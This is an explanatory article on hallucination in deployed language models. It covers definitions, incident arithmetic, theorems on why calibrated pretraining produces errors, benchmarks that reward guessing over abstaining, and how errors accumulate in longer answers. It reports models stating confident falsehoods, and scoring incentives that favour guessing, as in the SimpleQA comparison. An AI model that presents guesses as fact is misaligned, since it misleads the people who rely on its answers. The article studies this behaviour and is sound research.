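# Hallucination in deployed language models: error rates, volume of use and incidents

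## What a hallucination is and how it becomes an incident

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to look things up, summarise documents and draft letters. Some of what these systems write is false, and the false sentences usually look just like the true ones. A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is commonly called a hallucination.

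Many hallucinations do no damage because the user spots the mistake or never acts on the answer. Occasionally someone does act on it, and a patient gets the wrong treatment or a lawyer cites a case that does not exist. How often that happens depends on the model's accuracy, how many people use the model, and what they do with its answers.

### False against a text, false against the world

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of each kind. In the first, a news article reports that a company's quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion missed the $2.3 billion that analysts expected, but the model writes in its summary that the company beat expectations. Anyone with the article can see that the summary contradicts it. In the second, a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model names Haruki Murakami instead of Jon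 Fosse. The user has no document to compare the answer with, so they have to look elsewhere or trust the model.

A model can also make statements that a source neither supports nor contradicts. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary of an article about Paris that adds a sentence about the city's rainforest, the largest in Europe. That addition is absurd, but others can be true. Researchers who study summarisation have counted any unsupported addition as a hallucination, even if it is true. Liu and colleagues instead label each claim true, false or unknown and count only the false ones. Two careful graders could therefore report different hallucination rates for the same summaries.

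Whether a reply counts as a hallucination also depends on the reference used to judge it. Suppose a user supplies a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination if judged against the passage, but correct if judged against the real world. Liu and colleagues want every test to state what it treats as true, what the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Without these details, a claim that some technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" is hard to interpret.

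*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a standardised test, defines a hallucination as output that conflicts with the user's input or with the model's training data. It treats conflict with the world as a separate problem, "factuality". Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers in late 2024 that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. The answer is wrong, because Paris had just hosted them, but under this definition it is not a hallucination. The paper gives decent reasons for the distinction, which are that the truth about the world can be hard to establish and that the two problems need different fixes. This may well be the better definition for someone fixing a model. It works badly for counting harm, because a person who relies on the outdated answer is misled whether or not it counts as a hallucination. Counting incidents requires checking output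 against the world and any text the user supplied.

The last part of the definition is confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, define hallucinations as "confident, plausible falsehoods", and Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, say that "I don't know" is not one. A confident error gives the reader no cue to check it, unlike an admission of doubt. Kim and colleagues reviewed text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Twenty-three thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. A published "hallucination rate"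 may therefore include answers in which the model expressed uncertainty.

### Why some authors prefer "confabulation"

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) object that language models have no sensory experience, so the word suggests a process that isn't happening. They propose "confabulation", the clinical term for producing false details without recognising them as false or meaning to deceive, as patients with dementia or certain brain injuries do. They concede that fewer people know this word.

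The US National Institute of Standards and Technology adopted the term "confabulation" in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). A footnote there records the complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human traits to software, though "confabulation" arguably does too. *Confabulation* (2024), a paper that defends the value of hallucinated output, concedes that "hallucination" and "confabulation" are both anthropomorphising analogies from psychiatry.

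A more practical problem is that researchers have since given "confabulation" narrower, conflicting meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines a confabulation as an answer that is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Its example is a model that, given identical instructions, sometimes names the right target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes the wrong one. Kim and colleagues use the word for almost the opposite, an error that persists through every rephrasing and change of settings they try, probably because the model lacks the knowledge or cannot access it. They would call the sotorasib error a "semantic illusion", their term for an error that some equivalent prompt corrects. "Hallucination" is therefore still the safer general term, even though it is a poor metaphor.

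### How a system arrives at an answer

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, much as autocomplete does. Kalai and colleagues give the example of completing "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on…". If that birthday never appeared in the training text, the pretrained model may fill in a date anyway, because a date normally follows those words. In post-training, developers train the model further to follow instructions and to score well on graded tasks. This removes many errors but not all, partly because common grading methods reward a guess over an answer of "I don't know".

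A deployed model can answer in two ways. A closed-book answer, like the Murakami answer, draws only on what the model learned in training. For a search-based answer, the system first fetches documents from the web or a company's files, and the model writes its reply from them. The reply is grounded if the source it cites, or one the model was given, supports it.

An answer can be grounded in a document and still be false. Bang and colleagues imagine a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, which a model could report faithfully and be wrong. A model can also fail to use an accurate document. In another of Liu and colleagues' invented cases, the retrieved page states that Freedonia is a fictional country without a capital, but the model still answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the coast.

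The model can also abstain, which means responding without stating the fact, for example by saying "I don't know" or asking for more context. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek "What does PGGB stand for?", none of them abstained and all three were wrong. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another a closed-end investment fund, and the third "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Abstaining would have prevented these false answers but left the user without an answer, whereas a search might have found the right one. Bang and colleagues make the same distinction between the two remedies, noting that abstaining stops hallucinated content but adds no knowledge.

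### What to count

An error rate is the share of units that contain a hallucination, and it means little unless the unit is stated. The smallest unit is the claim, a single factual statement. An answer contains several claims, a conversation contains several answers, and one user may have many conversations.

In an invented log of 100 answers with ten claims each, 20 of the 1,000 claims are false, so the claim-level rate is 2%. The false claims are in ten of the answers, so the answer-level rate, the share of answers with at least one false claim, is 10%. The answers came from 25 conversations, eight of which (32%) contain a false claim. Ten people held the 25 conversations, and six of them (60%) received a false claim. A company could accurately advertise the 2% and a critic could accurately publish the 60%.

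Both Liu and colleagues and Kalai and colleagues count a whole answer as an error if it contains at least one false claim. This rule is simple but coarse, since the earnings summary, with two false claims out of three, and a long essay with a single wrong date each count as one error. Counting individual claims avoids that problem, but someone then has to decide how to split a paragraph into claims and whether "X is likely true" is the same claim as "X is true". Liu and colleagues hold that it is not, and they treat the splitting as a design decision that a test's designers must make visible.

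### From answers to incidents

A hallucination becomes an incident when someone relies on or publishes the uncaught error and harm, financial cost or a formal sanction follows. NIST similarly says the risk arises when users believe false content and then act on it or pass it on. One of its examples is a faulty summary of patient records that leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, which proposes common definitions for regulators, distinguishes an AI hazard, which could cause harm, from an AI incident, which has caused it. The OECD's list of harms covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of legal rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. For hallucinations, it makes sense to add financial cost and formal sanctions to that list.

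The number of incidents is a product of five factors:

incidents = answers given × share that assert checkable facts × share of those with a material error × share of those errors uncaught × share of uncaught errors relied on with harm

The first factor is the volume of use over some period. The second excludes poems, rewritten emails and other answers that make no checkable claims. An error is material if it could affect what the user does, which depends on the setting. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator. An error is uncaught if neither the system nor the user notices it before someone relies on it.

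The following values are invented, to show the arithmetic. They are not estimates for any real system.

| Step | Invented value | Left per day |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Assert checkable facts | 60% | 600,000 |
| Contain a material error | 5% | 30,000 |
| Go uncaught | 20% | 6,000 |
| Someone relies on them, with harm | 5% | 300 |

In this example, 95% of factual answers are free of material error, users or systems catch four errors in five, and most uncaught errors do no harm. That still leaves 300 incidents a day, or about 110,000 a year. The risk per answer is 0.03%, which most users would consider negligible.

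The formula is exact only if each share refers to what is left after the previous step. For example, the 20% has to be the share of these 30,000 errors that these users fail to catch. In practice, the available figures come from different places, such as an error rate from a trivia test and a detection rate from a laboratory study with students. Multiplying them gives a number that doesn't describe any particular system. NIST considers the downstream scale of confabulation difficult to estimate.

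Because the factors multiply, cutting any one of them by a given percentage cuts the number of incidents by the same percentage. Lowering the uncaught share from 20% to 10% would prevent 150 incidents a day, as many as halving the error rate would. Improving the model's accuracy is one of several ways to reduce incidents, though it gets most of the attention.

Growth in use can cancel out a fall in the error rate. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international expert review, describes hallucinations as having become less common. Suppose the error rate in the example halves, to 2.5%, while use doubles to 2,000,000 answers a day. Then 1,200,000 answers assert checkable facts, 30,000 of them contain a material error, 6,000 errors go uncaught, and 300 incidents result each day, as before. If use instead grew tenfold, the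 error rate would have to fall to 0.5% to hold the total steady.

Heavier use of a model increases the number of errors but doesn't change the error rate, as long as the kinds of questions stay the same. A model that errs in 5% of its factual answers will make about 50 errors in a thousand answers and about 50 million in a billion.

They may not stay the same, though. People who find a system useful for simple questions may start asking it harder ones, and the measured error rate can then rise even though the model hasn't changed. Users can also become less careful about checking answers. NIST warns that people may over-rely on these systems as they become more reliable. Kim and colleagues add that as models express uncertainty more often, the remaining errors are mostly confident ones, which readers have the least reason to check. Suppose that in the scenario with doubled use and a halved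 error rate, users also check less carefully, and the uncaught share rises from 20% to 30%. There are then 450 incidents a day, even though the model makes half as many errors per factual answer as it did at the start.

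## Why training leaves a model with errors

Developers have cut hallucination considerably since the early chatbots, but they haven't eliminated it. Training text contains plenty of falsehoods for a model to repeat, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a model pretrained on error-free text should still generate falsehoods. They also argue that the usual way of grading models keeps many of those falsehoods in the finished product. This second claim is an argument about incentives and has less evidence behind it than the first.

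### Telling true statements from false ones

A program can avoid stating falsehoods by answering "I don't know" to every question, or by only copying sentences from an error-free text. Pretraining is instead meant to produce a model whose probabilities match the kind of text it learned from, including sentences that weren't in its training data. The theorem applies to models that do this reasonably well.

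Kalai and colleagues start from an easier task, which they call the "is-it-valid" problem. A learner must sort statements into valid and invalid, when half of them come from the (true) training text and half are picked at random from all the plausible falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same work, gives examples from spelling and birthdays. Spelling follows patterns, so a learner can tell that "Greatings. How kan eye help?" is invalid without having seen that sentence before. "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" is valid and "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" isn't, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a learner that has never come across these people can only guess.

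A language model can do this sorting too, because it gives every statement a probability. Statements above some cutoff count as valid and the rest as invalid. The cutoff in the theorem is one divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. Theorem 1 then links how badly a model sorts to how often it generates something false:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the answer-level error rate of the texts that the model generates.
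- err_iiv is the misclassification rate, the share of the half-and-half pile that the model sorts wrongly.
- |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible false ones. Falsehoods usually far outnumber truths, so this ratio is usually small.
- δ (delta) measures one kind of miscalibration. Take all the statements above the cutoff, add up the probability that the model gives them, and compare it with the probability that they have in the training text. The gap is δ.

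The proof treats the two kinds of sorting mistake separately. If the model puts a falsehood above the cutoff, it generates that falsehood with a probability above 1/|E|. That is more than twice the falsehood's share of the pile, which is 1/(2|E|) because the falsehoods share half the pile equally. Now suppose the model puts true statements below the cutoff. If δ is small, the model has to generate statements below the cutoff about as often as the training text contains them. True statements can account for only a little of that output, at most |V|/|E|, so the rest is false.

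In an invented example, someone asks for the birthday of a person whom the training text never mentions, and the text always answers such questions with a date. Theorem 2, the version of the theorem for questions, counts responses per question. Here there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". A calibrated model has no information about which date is right, so it gives each a probability of 1/365, just under the cutoff of 1/364. It therefore classifies every date as invalid, including the right dates, which make up half of the examples, so the misclassification rate is 50%. Doubling that and subtracting 2/364 gives a minimum error rate of 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

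A model can avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know". It gives that answer a probability of 1, while the answer's probability in the training text is 0, so δ is 1 and the minimum error rate falls below zero. Error-free models are therefore possible, but the theorem shows that a model can't be both well calibrated and free of errors on questions where it can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

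Pretraining pushes models towards calibration. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. δ is a weaker check because it tests calibration at only one cutoff. During pretraining, a model is penalised more when it gives less probability to the text that actually comes next. If its high-probability statements had too much or too little probability overall, scaling them all down or up would reduce the penalty, so training should already have made that change. OpenAI's published results for GPT-4 fit this. The pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but it lost much of that calibration after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training.

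Kalai and colleagues' minimum error rate assumes error-free training data. Real training text contains mistakes, so they expect real error rates to be higher. Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the text wouldn't fix the problem. A calibrated model would learn to abstain about as often as "I don't know" appears in the text, and it would still guess the rest of the time.

### Facts that appear only once

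Theorem 1 does not specify the size of the misclassification rate. Kalai and colleagues estimate it for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, by counting those that appear exactly once in the training text.

The idea goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she saw only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species she hasn't seen is about 20%. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday statements in a training text concern people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of further birthday statements will concern people whose birthday never appeared. The model can memorise the dates that appeared once, but it can't know the dates that never appeared, so the unavoidable errors fall on those. The supplement to the paper by Kalai and colleagues makes this step exact. Training can't depend on an answer that the training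 text doesn't contain, so the true answer can be treated as if it were chosen at random after training. No sorting rule can do better than chance on an answer chosen that way.

In full, Theorem 3 puts the error rate, with at least 99% probability, at no less than

sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples and ln is the natural logarithm. Kalai and colleagues summarise this as a rule that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should err on at least 20% of them. The rule leaves out the corrections, which matter for small training sets. With a million examples and perfect calibration, the minimum is only about 8%. With a hundred million it is about 18%. They also show that a calibrated model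 can come close to this minimum, so no proof could raise it by much.

Country capitals appear many times in training text. Almost none appear only once, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate for them, and models rarely get them wrong. The same is true of Einstein's birthday, but not of a date printed once in a local obituary. The theorem's error rate assumes that people ask about facts in proportion to how often those facts appear in the training text. People who ask mostly about obscure subjects should expect a higher rate.

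Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by varying how many facts appeared only once in the training data. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on film facts such as actor, director and year. As the share of once-seen facts rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. It didn't reach 100% because miscalibration, which the theorem subtracts, also increased.

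They then trained small T5 and GPT-2 models on invented biographies and again found fewer hallucinations when fewer facts appeared only once. The theorem also implies that a worse-calibrated model can hallucinate less. To test this, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times late in training. The smallest T5 model became overconfident about those examples, and its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. In the GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition lowered it by 8–10%.

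These results support the theorem, but they come only from small, old models and invented or very simple facts. The paper's independent review was also weaker than usual. The paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which match the initials and employers of Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, two of the people who proved the theorem.

### Why later training doesn't remove the errors

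Post-training can correct many of the errors that pretraining produces. Its objective is no longer to match the training text, so calibration no longer imposes a minimum error rate. Post-training has made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. It can also teach them to say "I don't know", which leaves the question of why they don't say it more often.

Kalai and colleagues blame these errors on how tests are scored. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. A guess therefore has a higher expected score than an abstention whenever it has any chance of being right, as it does for students in an exam without penalties for wrong answers. Because developers choose training data, methods and finished models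 partly by their scores, Kalai and colleagues argue, the process favours models that guess. They propose that tests state a penalty for wrong answers in the question.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined how ten popular benchmarks from four public leaderboards score "I don't know". Nine give it essentially no credit, including tests of multiple-choice science questions (GPQA), competition mathematics (MATH), software repairs (SWE-bench) and very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam). The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies to real user requests out of ten. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a made-up answer.

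The survey covers a small sample of ten benchmarks from mid-2025, chosen by the paper's authors. The paper mentions that HELM, the large collection behind one of the leaderboards, also contains tests on which "I don't know" is sometimes the correct answer. More importantly, a survey of how tests award points can't show how much hallucination the scoring causes. That would require training the same model under two scoring rules and comparing the results.

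The closest thing to proof of this is a comparison of two OpenAI models from 2025, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The comparison includes one run with the plain questions and one with an added note telling the model to guess, because only correct answers earn credit.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
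| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini gives 46 more right answers per thousand than GPT-5-mini, but also 560 more wrong ones. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy counts only the right answers, so it places o4-mini higher. When both models are told to guess, they give nearly the same number of wrong answers, and GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. Most of the difference on the plain questions therefore came from o4-mini guessing more often.

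GPT-5-mini also tended to abstain on questions it would have got wrong. It was right on about 43% of the plain questions it chose to answer. When told to guess, it answered roughly another 62% of the questions, but its share of right answers rose by only about 6 points, or about one right answer for every ten extra attempts.

The comparison illustrates the incentive but doesn't prove its effect, because the two models differ in many ways besides how their developer graded them. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy, so developers can resist the pressure when they want to.

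### How a model comes to answer or decline

If GPT-5-mini abstains mostly on questions it would get wrong, it must contain information about which questions those are. Researchers have found signals of this kind in smaller models.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied two models from Google's Gemma 2 family in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate signals, most of which are off at any moment. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some signals switched on almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four categories. One "unknown" signal responded to "Michael Joordan" and to the non-existent film "20 Angry Men".

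The researchers then changed the signals to test whether they affected the model's behaviour. With the "unknown" signal turned up, the smaller Gemma model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it also declined a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the "unknown" signal from the model's weights made it refuse much less often. Turning up the "known" signal reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it led the model to invent facts about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta.

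Ferrando and colleagues found these signals in the pretrained model, and the same signals controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training seems to have connected "I don't know" to a signal that already existed. This fits Kalai and colleagues' account quite well. Pretraining produces a model that guesses when it lacks a fact, but the model also contains some information about which facts it lacks.

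Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the company sold. The full study is Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. By default, a group of internal features pushes the model to decline by replying that there isn't enough information. A "known entity" feature suppresses this group when a familiar name comes up, so the model answers a question about Michael Jordan but declines one about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model claimed fairly consistently that he plays chess.

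The same thing can happen without any interference. A model may recognise a name but have no other information about the person, and the familiar name still suppresses the default refusal, so the model produces a plausible answer. A name can appear thousands of times in training text while a particular fact about the person appears once or never, so a mechanism that responds to names will sometimes allow an answer when the model should refuse. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), which probes four Polish models on athletes, cities, writers and musicians, also treats familiarity with a name and reliability about the facts as separate things to test.

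Both studies have the advantage that the researchers changed the signals and saw the answers change. But Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the model. The much larger models of 2026 also may not decline questions in the same way.

### Errors on facts the model has

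Models also get facts wrong that appear often in their training data, so missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Made-up references, for example, have been among the best-known hallucinations. Yet books and articles appear many times on web pages, CVs and reference lists, so few should be once-only facts. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause in this case is the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

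Letter counting is a clearer example of an error that comes from lacking a good method. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the answer is 1. Language models handle text in chunks of several letters, which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that works through problems in writing before answering, spelled the word out and got it right.

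*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this kind of failure. In one test, a model reads a short biography that fits either of two similar scientists, followed by a fact that rules one of them out, and then has to choose between them. Across 2,925 questions and eight model configurations from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% in the setting that relied most on the model's memory. In many cases, the model chose the wrong scientist even though it answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact separately, with web search turned off.

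The second test by Hu and colleagues has 500 everyday choices in which the tempting option breaks a practical constraint, such as the task requiring a vehicle. Gemini got 3.6% of them wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. Hu and colleagues conclude that a frequent association from the training text can outweigh what the prompt asks. *To Know or Not To Know?* (Sedova, Litschko and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar problem with names that can refer to more than one thing. Models chose the right meaning only 85% of the time on average, even though they often had the relevant knowledge.

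The experiments by Hu and colleagues are more convincing than their theory. The theory assumes that once the prompt has named the two candidates, the rest of it doesn't change which one the model favours. If that were strictly true, a model would always pick the better-known scientist, whatever the deciding fact. But the best configuration had an error rate of 2.5%, so it used the deciding fact nearly every time. Both tests also force a choice, so they can't show whether the model would have made the same mistake if it could have said it was unsure.

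None of this contradicts Theorem 1, which holds whatever the reason for the misclassification. A model that picks the wrong scientist despite having the facts errs because it misclassifies the answers. But the theorem's generality makes it less informative. It gives a usable number for facts that appear only once in the training data, because those can be counted. When a model errs on facts it has, the theorem attributes the error to a poor model but doesn't identify what went wrong.

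### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Several authors have concluded that no language model can be free of hallucination. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) makes this claim, and Hu and colleagues list the paper among the formal accounts that derive hallucination from basic limits on learning. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) notes that a model which gives every possible text some positive probability will sometimes hallucinate by definition. That probability could be minute, so the paper sets out to calculate how large the hallucination rate must be.

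Kalai and colleagues now reject the general claim and argue that hallucination is inevitable only for calibrated pretrained models. They describe a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It can answer questions such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and it never hallucinates because it answers "I don't know" to everything else. They accept that some problems, such as decrypting a well-encrypted message, are too hard for any computer, but say "I don't know" is a valid answer to those too. Vempala (2025), in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, said that post-training could in principle reduce the rate to zero.

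The preprint's narrow claim is correct, since one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every possible model. But nobody would pay for the database program, which can only answer the questions on its list. The preprint cites theoretical work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce some of the valid output.

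A useful model that never hallucinated would need to recognise every case in which its answer is wrong, and current models recognise only some of them. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the SimpleQA questions and still answered another 21% incorrectly. Its developer could make it decline more often, but it would then also decline some of the 16% that it answered correctly.

Theorem 1 doesn't determine how many errors remain after such a choice, because it sets a minimum only while δ is small, and post-training can make δ large. A deployed chatbot's error rate could be well below that of its pretrained version, or above it if post-training rewarded guessing, and only measurement can show which.

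## Why longer answers and conversations contain more errors

The theorem and tests in the previous section mostly concern single facts, such as one person's birthday. Chatbots usually give longer answers, and each extra claim is another chance to be wrong. If every claim in an answer has the same probability p of being false, and the claims are independent of one another, the probability that an answer with n claims contains at least one false claim is

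1 − (1 − p)^n

Here 1 − p is the probability that a single claim is true, and raising it to the power n gives the probability that all n claims are true.

| Claims in the answer | Answers with an error, if 1% of claims are false | Answers with an error, if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |

Independence means that one false claim in an answer does not change the chance of another. Real errors tend to cluster, because a model with little information about a subject will probably get several facts about it wrong. In the first section's invented log, each answer has ten claims and 2% of all claims are false. The formula predicts that 18.3% of these answers contain an error, but only 10% did, because the faulty answers averaged two false claims each.

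The answer-level rate, or the share of answers with at least one false claim, equals the average number of false claims per answer divided by the average number per faulty answer (in the log, 0.2 divided by 2, or 10%). The rate therefore falls when the same number of false claims is clustered in fewer answers.

### Fewer false claims, almost as many faulty answers

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report, compares GPT-5.5 with its predecessor, GPT-5.4. OpenAI reports that the new model's individual claims are "23% more likely to be factually correct", but that its answers contain a factual error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.5's tendency to make more claims per answer.

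Read literally, the wording means that the share of correct claims rose by 23%, which is possible only if at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct. OpenAI more likely means that the share of false claims fell by 23%. It described the previous upgrade that way in *Introducing GPT-5.4*, which reported that GPT-5.4's claims were "33% less likely to be false" than GPT-5.2's and that its answers were 18% less likely to contain any error.

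On that second reading, GPT-5.5's answers would have to contain about 1.26 times as many claims as GPT-5.4's. When errors are rare, the answer-level error rate is roughly the number of claims per answer times the claim-level rate. The answer-level rate fell to 0.97 of its old value and the claim-level rate to 0.77, and 0.97/0.77 is about 1.26. For example, suppose GPT-5.4 made ten claims per answer and 1% of them were false, so that 9.6% of its answers contained an error. GPT-5.5 would then get 0.77% of its claims wrong, and with 12.6 claims per answer, 9.3% of its answers would contain an error. With ten claims per answer, 7.4% would.

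The 26% is only an estimate. If GPT-5.4 made 50 claims per answer and got 5% of them wrong, nearly all its answers would contain an error, and 15% more claims would be enough to produce OpenAI's figures. A change in how errors cluster could also explain part of the gap. The same rough calculation for GPT-5.4 gives about 22% more claims per answer than GPT-5.2.

Most of the additional claims may be true and useful, though they add little for someone who needed only one fact. For someone who copies a whole answer into a report, the answer-level error rate matters, and it barely improved.

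These percentages come from testing the models on conversations that users of OpenAI's earlier models had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI warns that such conversations are especially prone to hallucination, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. If GPT-5.4 made some of the flagged errors, the sample would also favour GPT-5.5, because it would include questions that GPT-5.4 had happened to get wrong.

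### Why accuracy falls as an answer gets longer

Longer answers also have a higher error rate per claim, which the formula leaves out because it assumes that every claim is equally reliable. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words. About 94.5% of the claims were true in the 100-word biographies, but only 90.5% in the 500-word ones. Descriptions of 140 other subjects showed a smaller drop, from 98.1% to 96.9%. If a 500-word biography contains five times as many claims as a 100-word one, it contains nearly nine times as many false ones.

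The exact figures are uncertain because a program checked the claims using Wikipedia and Google, and it agreed with human annotators on only 89% of claims. Longer answers include more obscure details, which are harder to confirm online, so the actual drop may be smaller than the program measured.

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for it:

- **Early errors cause later ones.** They altered the opening sentence of each biography to make it false, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and let GPT-4o continue. The accuracy of everything after that sentence hardly changed (91.2%, against 90.8% with the original opening).
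- **The model copes badly with a long text.** They had GPT-4o write about a person's early life or personal life at various lengths, followed by 200 words on the person's career. The career section stayed about 92.5% accurate however much text came before it.
- **The model runs out of facts it knows well.** They compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 200 words on each of two parts. Covering two parts raised accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

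The researchers conclude that longer answers contain more errors mainly because the model runs out of reliable facts. This fits the previous section's account of facts that appear only once in the training text. A short biography can use only the best-documented facts, while a longer one needs details that the model may have seen once or never.

The experiment with the false opening is less conclusive than it looks, because little else in a biography depends on the exact date of birth. The model could therefore continue correctly from a wrong date. If it instead confused two people with the same name, that error could affect everything that follows.

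### Whether one error leads to the next

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), a single-author preprint from July, argues that errors lead to further errors and that the effect is stronger in larger models. The main evidence comes from Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The models range from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

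Chakrabarti had the models write long answers and used Claude with web search to check each claim. He then fitted a curve to the results to estimate the claim-level error rate at the start of an answer and its relative rise by the end. The table gives his figures for LongFact++, a set of questions on many subjects. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Parameters | Claims false at the start | Relative rise by the end | Claims false at the end |
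|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 14% | 72% |
| 1.7 billion | 38% | 49% | 57% |
| 4 billion | 27% | 87% | 49% |
| 8 billion | 21% | 97% | 42% |
| 14 billion | 19% | 82% | 34% |
| 32 billion | 11% | 153% | 28% |

Relative decay grows with model size, though not at every step. Larger models are still more accurate at both the start and the end of an answer. The error rate rises by 9 percentage points for the smallest model, 23 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 17 for the largest, so the rise doesn't keep growing with size.

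The paper's most striking figure, a 39-fold increase in decay, comes from a biography test and is even less informative. The error rate rose by 6% in relative terms for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 230% for the largest model. But the smaller model got about 90% of its claims wrong at the start, so its error rate could rise by at most 11% before reaching 100%, while the largest model started at 14%.

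A third test, on 48 subjects taken from real chatbot conversations, better supports the claim in the paper's title. At the start of the answer, 45% of the 32-billion-parameter model's claims were false, compared with 66% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. By the end, the same calculation gives about 85% and 88%, so the larger model had lost nearly all of its advantage.

Chakrabarti also found that false claims clustered strongly. The 8-billion-parameter model's next claim was false 23% of the time after a true claim and 65% of the time after a false one. If the accuracy of each claim depended only on that of the claim before it, about 6% of ten-claim answers would be free of errors. If claims were independent, with the same overall error rate of about 40% per claim, the figure would be 0.6%.

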